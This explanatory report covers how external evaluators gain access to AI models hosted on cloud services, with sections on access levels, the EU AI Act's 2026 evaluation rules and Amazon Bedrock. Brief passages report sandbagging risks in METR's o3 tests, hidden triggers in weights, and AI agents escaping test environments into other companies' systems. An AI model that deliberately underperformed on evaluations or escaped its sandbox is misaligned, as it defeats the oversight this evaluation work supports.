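# Defining the scope of evaluator access to AI systems hosted on cloud infrastructure

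## What outside evaluators need to reach, and who holds it

An external evaluation of an AI system is a test or audit by someone outside the company that developed it, such as a research group, a specialist firm or a government institute. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities (help with cyberattacks, for example), ways around a model's safeguards, and biased or unreliable answers. Their findings depend on which parts of the system they can reach. A large language model, the kind of AI that answers in text, runs on servers that often belong to a cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet. Many people use the model only through a product that another company built. Each of these companies can grant access only to the part of the system it controls. An access agreement therefore has to specify which system the evaluator may examine and how deeply.

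### The parts of a running service and who holds them

The core of a chatbot is its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can run on other machines. Serving software loads the weights into memory, queues incoming requests and picks the words of each answer. The hardware consists of specialised chips, the servers that house them and the connections between them. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's text and that the user normally never sees. Filters check the text going in and the text coming out and can block either; many are small AI models called "classifiers". Many services also give the model tools, such as web search or a customer database. Logs record requests, answers and errors.

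Four kinds of company can hold what an outside evaluator needs. The developer trains the model and puts it on the market. (EU law calls this company the "provider", a word that technical papers often use for the host.) The host operates the machines the model runs on. A reseller handles sign-in and billing, and the deployer builds a product on the model or uses it in its own work. One company can fill several of these roles. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an ordinary customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client company adds guardrails and its own knowledge base. Each sees and controls only the components it manages.

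The developer of a closed model normally holds the weights and the training records. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes how a developer that runs its model on rented servers also keeps the serving software, while the cloud company owns and operates the servers and the links between the chips. The weights of a model in service sit in the chips' memory for long periods, so someone with access to the hardware could copy them piece by piece. The developer can give an evaluator access to the software, but only the cloud company can let the evaluator into the data centre.

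Other arrangements divide responsibility differently. The US developer Anthropic offers its Claude models to customers in several ways. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs the models itself. On another service, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs them and AWS supplies only sign-in, access control and billing. AWS warns customers that its own certifications and audit reports do not cover Claude Platform on AWS, so an evaluator cannot rely on those reports for that service. Claude runs as at least three separate services, since according to Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS uses a different pool of computing capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, the interface through which a customer's program sends requests to a model.

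Microsoft's marketplace for AI models, Foundry, makes the difference harder to see. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, each Claude model appears once in the catalogue, but some models have two hosting options. Anthropic operates the service in both cases, either on Azure (Microsoft's cloud) or on its own infrastructure. Azure is the default when a model offers both. Claude Opus 5.5 offers both, but its code-execution tool works only on Anthropic's infrastructure, and trying to use it on Azure returns an error. Two evaluators testing "Claude Opus 5.5 on Foundry" could therefore have access to different tools.

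System prompts pile up in a similar way. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, points out that each organisation along the chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing. If the model then starts treating one group of people worse than another, a company cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one, or the two together.

In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues named this limited view the "accountability horizon". As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes it, a company sees little of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by following a model from developer to deployer to user. Users know best what they will do with the model, but they may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the chain has already found. These arguments are based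 on the structure of the industry, not on a count of audits that went wrong, though the product documentation from Anthropic and AWS fits them well.

Auditing researchers were slow to take up the point. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies and surveyed 128 practitioners about them. The practitioners strongly supported 41 and added one that had not come out of the literature review, on external components and supply-chain dependencies. It is the only requirement in the final set without ratings, because it came from the survey itself.

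### How deep the access goes

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for material beyond the model itself.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This can prove that a failure exists, since a single prompt that draws out working attack code is enough. But from the outputs alone, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model declined a question or a filter in front of the model blocked it.

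Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This helps with rare events. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but one who can read the token probabilities can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying those of its tokens. But the strongest searches for weaknesses need gradients, which measure how the output would shift with small changes to the input or the weights.

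White-box access gives an evaluator the model's weights, gradients and activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it produces an answer. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box tester who suspects that a model flatters conservatives and liberals differently can only collect conversations and compare them. A white-box tester can also check whether the activations contain any information about the user's politics. If they do not, that is much better evidence that the model will not flatter users according to their politics. But an evaluator cannot learn from the weights what the developer put into the training data or what its staff found when they tested the model.

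Evaluators need outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results and conversations with staff. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. But documents alone do not let an evaluator test the model they describe.

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, the outside audits that developers had agreed to were, as far as the public knew, black-box, with auditors given at most limited documents as well. Google had argued to EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. Their main argument against relying on queries is that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so a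 finite set of tests can reveal failures but never rule them out. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, defends black-box access as the least an auditor should have, which is compatible with calling it insufficient. It argues that a query gives evidence about how the specific system being queried would behave in practice. This matters for hosted systems because activations from a copy in the developer's laboratory give deeper evidence, but the copy may run with different filters and a different prompt from the version customers use.

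*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for independent researchers and users. This seems to overstate auditors' access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed actual practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators got only black-box API access.

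### The access levels AL1 to AL3

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed scheme for describing access. It separates model access, model information and evaluation time, which earlier discussions tended to combine. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. Model information covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, each of which a developer can disclose in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form. Evaluation time is the number of working days the evaluator has. The scheme uses these to define three levels, each of which includes the access of the level before it.

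| Level | Model access | Main information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints (snapshots from training); versions without training to refuse; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt and tools; topics in and out of the training data; statements about internal tests; a list of safeguards with performance figures | At least 20 business days |
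| AL2 | Fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and for running the model; methods of the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the datasets; full internal reports; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

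Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases that are markedly more capable, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also interpret the levels as three grades of the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for. Good access of one kind does not make up for the lack of another. A hidden trigger in the weights is hard to find by querying, however much documentation comes with the model. An evaluator with one week, the time outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in 2025, cannot do much with deep access.

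The scheme's inventors placed each kind of access based on what companies had made public, and they concede that private arrangements may have gone further. At the time of writing, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so AL3 is more a proposal than a description of existing practice.

Papers also disagree about what counts as black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues treat the model's written reasoning as black-box material, but the glossary of Brundage and colleagues lists it as grey-box. The same glossary lists training data as white-box, although it is elsewhere the standard example of outside-the-box access. The parties to a contract that promises only "grey-box access" could therefore understand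 it quite differently, so a list of permitted operations is safer.

The levels have a larger gap for models on other companies' machines, because they grade how deep the access goes but don't record where the model runs or who runs it. If one evaluator fine-tunes a model and reads token probabilities through the developer's API, and another does the same through a cloud company's platform, both could report AL2 despite testing different running copies. Charnock and colleagues come closest to this problem when they note that a developer may change a model so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. The proposed remedies for leaks don't account for hosting either. Casper and colleagues propose that evaluators run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or that they work at the developer's premises.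 Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that hide data even from the machine's operator, are another option. But on a cloud platform the servers and premises don't belong to the developer, so it can't offer them.

### Three ways to define the inspected system

An agreement can say which system it covers by naming machines, weights or a service.

A physical definition names machines, sites or cloud accounts. An inspector then knows where to go, but one service can spread over machines controlled by different organizations. For Claude deployments on Azure, Anthropic processes prompts and answers on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores content flagged by its safety systems there for review. It sends the scores from its safety classifiers to its own systems outside Azure. An inspector with full access to the Azure side could therefore read a flagged conversation but would not find its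 classifier score.

A weights-based definition names one exact set of weights, whoever runs it. It suits questions about the worst a model could do, for example if a thief stole it and removed the filters. It is less suited to what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, in which the same weights behave differently after somebody rewrites the system prompt, loosens a filter, switches on a tool or changes the rules that send some users to another model. Such changes may apply only to certain users or at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their second-lowest level of assurance to develop statistical signatures of a model, so that they can check whether the model they examined is the one in service. Auditors would then detect a swapped model, but they could still miss a changed tool or filter unless somebody also monitors the configuration.

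A functional definition covers the service and every component that shapes its outputs, wherever those components run. It comes closest to what the public uses, and it includes faults that start outside the model, which is why Vadlamani and colleagues ask for "operational audits" of infrastructure and logging. But the list of components has no clear end and may change. Neumann and Singh describe a content-moderation API that looks like one component to an outside auditor but contains a model, several filters, a queue for human review and layers of customisation. AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may choose those tools while they work, so the components involved can change with each request.

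A functional definition also excludes stored weights by design. They don't affect any answer that customers receive, so they fall outside the service until someone steals and runs them. Brundage and colleagues warn of companies that protect their public API well but their stored weights badly.

An agreement covers only what it names, whichever definition it uses. A developer may also have preview versions with partners, special versions for single customers and copies in a customer's own data centre, and a clean result for the flagship product is little evidence about these. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the others by the flagship "portfolio blindness" and would avoid it by auditing the whole company. However, their plan is for developers and leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems. It would cover a cloud company of that kind only through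 the developer's dealings with it.

### One model by three routes

In an invented case, a developer called Alder keeps its model's weights secret and sells access through its own API, which it runs on servers rented from a cloud company, Birch. A second cloud company, Cedar, has a licence to run a copy of the model and offers it on its own platform. A pharmacy chain has built an assistant for its customers on Cedar's platform. The table shows who could grant an evaluator each kind of access.

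| Route | API queries | Filter settings | Activations | Logs | Entry to the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's API, on Birch's servers | Alder | Alder | Alder | Alder for requests; Birch for hardware | Birch |
| Cedar's platform | Cedar | Cedar | Cedar, if Alder's licence allows | Cedar | Cedar |
| The pharmacy's assistant | The pharmacy, through its product | The pharmacy for its own filters; Cedar for the platform's | Cedar, if Alder's licence allows | The pharmacy for conversations; Cedar for requests to the model | Cedar for the model; the pharmacy or its own host for the rest |

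The entry for Birch follows *CloakLM*'s division of control on rented servers. The other cells follow from the terms of the example. A real contract could divide control differently, as the Foundry arrangement does when Anthropic operates a service on Microsoft's machines.

The number of these companies that must agree depends on how the agreement defines the system. If it covers Birch's servers, Alder and Birch can arrange access between them, but the evaluator won't see Cedar's copy. If it covers the weights, Alder can grant access alone, though only Cedar can let the evaluator confirm that its copy is the same. If it covers the pharmacy's assistant and everything that shapes its answers, the evaluator needs permission from the pharmacy and Cedar, and also from Alder for anything that the licence reserves.

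Suppose the evaluator asks all three services the same 200 questions about drug doses. The pharmacy's assistant gives dangerous advice on 30 of them, while Alder's API and Cedar's platform each do so on 2. The weights alone are then unlikely to be the cause. The problem more likely involves the system prompt, product database or filters that the pharmacy added. The evaluator can't tell which of these is at fault from queries alone, so it needs the pharmacy's permission to switch them off one at a time. Even full access to the activations on Alder's servers would not help identify the faulty component.

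If Cedar's platform also fails on 30 questions while Alder's API still fails on 2, the cause probably lies in a difference between the two services. Cedar may run an older version of the weights or a compressed copy, or its serving software may have a fault. To find out, the evaluator needs access to both Cedar's settings and Alder's reference copy so that it can compare them. The pharmacy, whose customers got the bad advice, can't grant access to either.

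Switching parts off one at a time also works only if the fault lies in a single part. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with soup, whose ingredients can't be separated once they have blended. The bad advice might appear only when the pharmacy's prompt is combined with Cedar's version of the model, even if the prompt is harmless with Alder's version and Cedar's version is harmless without the prompt. To find that, an evaluator would have to test the combination while the pharmacy and Cedar both keep their settings fixed.

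## The EU's 2026 rules on access to general-purpose models

An outside evaluator normally gets only the access each company agrees to provide. The same was largely true of the European Commission, the EU's executive, until the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand access and fine developers that refuse. An implementing regulation (a secondary law that fills in the details) sets out how the Commission may use these powers. Both laws make the developer responsible for giving access, even when another company runs the model.

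### Who may evaluate a model, and on what grounds

The power covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) to evaluate a model for two purposes. The Office can check whether the developer complies with the Act when the documents and answers it obtained under Article 91 are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

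CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. Article 92 makes it one for compliance checks, but when the Office investigates systemic risks, it can ask for the model without first showing that documents were insufficient.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation for it. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a period for providing access, and mention the fines for not providing it. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Before requesting access, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

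Article 92 has little detail on the access itself. It mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and leaves the rest to the implementing regulation.

### What an access decision can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation's rules on access are in the four paragraphs of Article 2.

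Under paragraph 1, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of the access, including the time limit for providing it. The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, for example for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it handles in a given time). These requirements matter because a slow connection can ruin an evaluation even when access is granted. If an evaluation has 500 tasks and an AI agent makes 200 calls to the model for each, the 100,000 calls take about 28 hours at 60 calls a minute, but two weeks at 5 calls a minute. Latency slows each task because the agent has to wait for one answer before it can make the next call. A task lasts about 7 minutes if each answer takes 2 seconds, and 100 minutes if each takes 30 seconds.

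Paragraph 2 lists the kinds of access, including APIs, "internal access", source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during interaction with the model. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the wording allows it to ask for more. Access to weights and system state could reach AL3, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. The only limit in the paragraph is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

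The same paragraph requires the developer to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A tight rate limit on the Commission's account could be such a constraint. So could a filter that blocks the test questions, if the evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do without the filter.

Under paragraph 3, the Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Paragraph 4 requires the developer to provide access without undue delay and within the time limit. The Commission must have access to all elements of the model that it needs for the purposes in Article 92.

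### Which system the rules cover

Article 2 mixes several definitions of the inspected system. Its list includes "infrastructure used for hosting", which is a physical definition because it refers to machines, and the weights as a separate item. Paragraph 4 is closer to a functional definition because it bases the scope on the purpose of the evaluation rather than a particular machine or file.

This gives the Commission some useful freedom. The Commission's experts would need to examine the machines that store the weights to find out whether thieves could steal a model, while they might not need to see any machines to test the model's skill at biology. But the definitions can conflict. Read alone, the phrase about infrastructure covers every machine that runs the model, including those irrelevant to the question under investigation. Paragraph 4 would exclude them, but it could include a component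 that paragraph 2 does not list, such as a host's compressed copy of the weights.

Paragraph 4 covers only elements of the model, so it is still narrower than a functional definition of a whole service. In the earlier example, the pharmacy chain's assistant uses Alder's model on Cedar's platform. The pharmacy's system prompt and product database are probably not elements of the model, so the Commission could evaluate the model thoroughly and never examine the prompt that caused the dangerous advice.

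According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also oversees complete AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and under Article 75a it can inspect the premises of the companies that provide them. This would cover a developer's own chatbot. The pharmacy did not make the model, so national authorities would normally oversee its assistant.

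Article 2 places all its duties on the developer. Article 92 requires the developer or its representative to give access, and the fines for failing to do so apply to developers of general-purpose models. The list includes the host's machines, but the host has no duty to give access to them. The Commission can therefore define the inspected system broadly but has power over only one of the companies that control it.

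### How the text changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe and BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, objected to much of Article 2. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) was more favourable. Actuaries use general-purpose models in insurance and pensions, and the association supported closer scrutiny but wanted clearer limits on it. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, defended the broad powers and asked for more.

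The table compares the final text with descriptions of the draft in these submissions, PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 | What commenters had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | No explicit upper limit | Appropriate to the evaluation's objectives | Actuarial Association of Europe and BSA: necessary and proportionate access |
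| Deadline | "Timely and effective" access | No undue delay, and a time limit in the decision | CCIA Europe: a stated period |
| Hosting infrastructure | Included | Included | BSA: only what the developer owns or controls |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, but expressly not the maximum | BSA: delete |
| System state | Inspect and modify | Inspect and modify | BSA: inspect only |
| Logging | Disable and remove | Disable | BSA and CCIA Europe: delete the power |
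| Independent experts | No declaration of interests; no formal way for developers to object | Declaration required; developers may submit reasoned observations | Uuk: declarations; CCIA Europe: a right to object |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks |

The regulation's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, do not mention the comments, so the table shows where a change matches a request but does not prove that the request caused it. The trade associations got better procedures and a general link between access and purpose, but the Commission did not remove any type of access from the list. It probably added some duties as well, since neither PPC Land nor Digital Watch mentions minimum latency, minimum throughput or the ban on impeding constraints in its account of the draft.

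### Access to other companies' machines

BSA raised the problem of hosted models most directly. It said that one model may run on several platforms at once, which makes it unclear what access to "the infrastructure" means. It added that developers often do not own the machines and may have no contractual or legal authority to give the Commission access to them. BSA also argued that Article 92 provides for access to a model, not to other companies' infrastructure. It asked the Commission to limit the developer's duty to infrastructure the developer owns or controls. For evaluations that need a host's machines, BSA wanted a separate procedure in which the Commission would deal directly with the host.

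Uuk's submission offers a partial reply, arguing that access to weights and infrastructure is important because tests through an API can miss some systemic risks. But neither the submission nor the final text explains how a developer could give access to machines that belong to someone else.

On its own, BSA's proposed limit would have let a developer avoid showing any infrastructure by hosting its model entirely on other companies' clouds. The separate, direct procedure would close that loophole. BSA's request for it is notable because the association's members include Microsoft and Oracle, which run large clouds and could have faced new duties.

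However, the Commission probably could not have created such duties in this regulation. An implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements, as CCIA Europe pointed out when it objected to a different article. Article 92 puts the duty to give access on the developer, so a matching duty for hosts would most likely require an amendment to the AI Act. In finance, EU legislation already gives supervisors direct powers over some cloud companies.

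### How much access is proportionate

CCIA Europe called the access in the draft unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted APIs to be the preferred method, clearly separated from deeper access, and cited Article 78(2) of the Act, under which the AI Office may request only strictly necessary data. BSA wanted the Commission to give up access to weights. It argued that governments increasingly expect developers to guard their weights closely, that anyone who obtains them can retrain the model for other purposes, and that if the EU can demand weights, less trustworthy governments may do the same. BSA thought API access with audit trails, joint testing or secure environments would be enough.

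Uuk's reply relies on the experience of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its tests were not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It also had limited access to the information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary API access is not enough, but weaker evidence that evaluators need access to weights or data centres, because a developer can show them the model's written reasoning without giving access to either.

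The disagreement about weights is partly about who keeps them. Having the Commission's experts examine the weights on the developer's own servers, without taking a copy, would address much of BSA's concern about theft. The final text allows this but does not require it. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company has already let the weights run on someone else's machines, although it could choose that company and negotiate the terms.

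The limit the Commission added is weaker than the one industry wanted. If an API would be enough to answer a question but experts could answer it faster with the weights, access to the weights might be appropriate without being necessary. A developer could still object under the strict-necessity rule in Article 78(2), so the change of wording may matter less than it seems.

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". A developer that lets hundreds of employees work with its weights would have to offer more access than a developer that lets only a few. For hosted models the standard may also be too low, since the developer's employees may have no access to the host's machines. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, models run in accounts that their developers cannot enter. The final wording lets the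 Commission ask for more access than employees have, but it does not increase the access a developer is able to provide.

Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them would show the full extent of the model's abilities, and testing with them would show how much risk remains. Evaluators who see only the released version may miss abilities that become dangerous once somebody bypasses the safeguards. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards. The Commission could probably still demand one, either because the developer's employees use it or because the safeguards would impede the evaluation, but it would have to justify the demand in each decision.

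BSA feared that the power to "modify" a system's state would let officials or their experts alter a model's behaviour while customers were using it. It considered Article 92 a power to evaluate models, not to intervene in them. But some of the most informative tests require changes, such as switching off a filter or altering the model's internal activity. Evaluators could avoid affecting customers by making these changes on a separate copy of the model. Article 2 does not require this, but the Commission can make it a condition of access.

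### Disabling the logs

Uuk supported the power to disable logging because a developer that can watch the Commission's tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA argued, in effect, that a developer without logs cannot check whether the Commission used its source code or weights only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe considered logging a security duty. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act requires developers to protect models with systemic risk adequately against cyber threats, and records of who had access are part of that protection. Disabling logging could also breach rules that data protection authorities or financial regulators enforce.

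The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that, without a record of the evaluation, the Commission may find it harder to show what its experts did and therefore to defend any measures it takes against the developer.

Both sides could get most of what they want if a third party held the record of the evaluation and kept it from the developer until the evaluation ended. This could work with either the jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA proposed or the controlled environments that CCIA Europe suggested, which keep the logging function. The final text allows this, because the Commission may have logging disabled only to the extent necessary. But Article 2 does not oblige the Commission to keep a record of its own.

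Disabling the logs also does not hide the evaluation from the developer, who learns from the access decision that tests are coming and may well set up the account that the Commission uses. The developer could then route requests from that account to a better-behaved version of the model. To detect this, evaluators would have to compare the answers they get with those that ordinary customers get.

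Some of a hosted model's logs belong to the host, but paragraph 3 applies only to the developer. The host's records might preserve the audit trail that the actuaries want. They might also show the host what the Commission was testing, and the Commission could not use Article 2 to stop the host from keeping them.

### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The regulation governs evaluations that the Commission carries out or commissions. Developers must also arrange outside tests themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, offers developers one way to meet their obligations. Google, Microsoft,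 OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, and Meta declined.

In its comments on the draft regulation, BSA wanted the regulation to follow the standard in Measure 3.5 of the Code. By BSA's account, that measure does not require developers to give evaluators their weights, and it permits access through an API, testing on the developer's premises or the use of secure hardware. But an evaluator under the Code works by agreement with the developer, while the Commission may be investigating whether the developer's account is true, in which case it is reasonable for the Commission to have deeper access.

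Article 2 of the regulation sets a deadline for providing access but no minimum for how long it must last. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as calling for at least 20 business days of access. Uuk had asked for evaluation periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk, with a power to extend them. The Commission left the length to each decision, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether to reserve capacity for a week or for several months.

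### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of receiving its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Some covered developers' security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

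In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a good argument for evaluations, since a developer's written answers can cover only what it knows.

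So far, though, the Commission seems to have relied on written answers. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that requests for information always come first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that the Commission had sent the two companies only such requests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The regulation allows it to open proceedings without an evaluation. No Article 92 evaluation of any developer appears to have become public by early December 2026.

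Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society and two other groups, backed by supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with every further step available, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results.

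The AI Office is meanwhile preparing for deeper evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its questions include how to define the scope of an assessment, expand it once work has begun, and resolve disputes about it. Article 2 sets no general rule on these questions, so the first access decisions will have to settle them case by case.

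### An open-weight model that its developer no longer hosts

Suppose a developer has published a model's weights and then closed its own service, and the Commission suspects that the model could substantially help with cyberattacks. The Commission can download the weights, run them on its own machines and examine every activation without asking anyone. It also controls the logs and decides how much computing power to use. Article 92 would still help it obtain what the developer did not publish, such as source code or a version of the model from before safety training.

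The developer has no hosting infrastructure to show. Read literally, the regulation might still cover every machine that runs the model, which BSA says could mean thousands of deployments across the EU. The developer may not know who operates those machines, let alone have a right to access them. But the Commission does not need them in this case, because it is evaluating what the weights can do. Paragraph 4 limits the duty to what the evaluation requires, which gives a sensible result here.

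The rules work less well when the Commission wants to investigate a particular host, such as one that runs the model with all filters removed. The evidence is then on the host's machines, and Article 92 gives the Commission no power to demand it from the host. Acting against the model would not solve the problem either, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them. The regulation allows the Commission, as an urgent interim measure, to stop a developer from making a model available on the market, but CCIA Europe warned that such measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

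### A closed model on another company's cloud

The earlier example is harder. In it, Alder runs its closed model on Birch's servers and Cedar runs a licensed copy. Suppose dangerous drug advice is common on Cedar's platform but rare on Alder's API. Suppose also that the Commission treats this as a sign of a systemic risk and orders Alder to provide the weights, source code, employee-level access and access to all the infrastructure that hosts the model.

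Alder can provide the weights, the code and full access to its own software, but not entry to Birch's data centre. It can pass on only the information from Cedar that its licence entitles it to see. If the licence does not cover Cedar's settings, the Commission gets a reference copy of the model but has nothing to compare it with.

The Commission could argue that the licence is one of the "other constraints" that a developer must not allow to impede an evaluation. On that reading, Alder should have negotiated inspection rights before it let Cedar run the model, and might be fined for not doing so. Alder would reply that Article 92 concerns access to the model, which it has given, and that it cannot lawfully open another company's servers. The wording supports either reading. Alder's case seems stronger for a licence signed before the regulation existed than for one signed afterwards, when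 it knew what the Commission might ask for. Developers therefore have a reason to write regulators' access into new hosting contracts, though the regulation does not require it.

Without such a contract, the Commission can still buy access to Cedar's platform like any other customer. It could use queries to confirm that the two services behave differently, but it would need Cedar's help to find the cause, and Cedar could refuse without breaching Article 92.

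## Amazon Bedrock: models run by the cloud company

Amazon Bedrock is a real service like the one Cedar offers in the earlier example, in which AWS itself runs other companies' models. The catalogue includes Anthropic's Claude and models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. AWS publishes how it separates developers from the running copies of their models, so readers can tell fairly precisely what a developer can still offer an evaluator once another company runs its model.

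### How a model gets onto Bedrock

According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers its model to AWS, Bedrock makes a "deep copy", in effect a complete and separate copy, of the developer's software for running and training the model. The copy goes into a Model Deployment Account, a cloud account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. There is one such account per developer in every AWS Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) where Bedrock is available. Developers have no access to these accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

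Anthropic can't let an evaluator into the Claude deployment on Bedrock because its own staff can't enter it. It can offer white-box access to a reference copy on its own servers, along with training records and conversations with staff, but it can't show that the copy on Bedrock behaves the same way. Bedrock is a clear example of the problem that BSA raised with the European Commission. A new clause in the contract between Anthropic and AWS would not be enough, since AWS would also have to build a means of access.

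AWS has reasons not to let an evaluator into a live deployment. It says Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model, which is meant to keep even AWS's operators away from customers' data, with exceptions for detecting abuse. An evaluator inside a live deployment could have more access than AWS's staff normally do. If the developer agreed, AWS could instead set up a separate deployment without customers and give the evaluator access to it. The evaluator would then have to check that the separate deployment matched the live one.

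In July 2026, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found that the US address for Claude Fable 5 sent requests to three Regions (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). If an evaluator sends 900 questions to that address and gets 30 dangerous answers, the evaluator can't tell from the answers alone whether each Region produced 10 or one Region produced all 30. An access agreement for Bedrock should therefore name the Regions as well as the model.

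### Retention modes and who reviews the prompts

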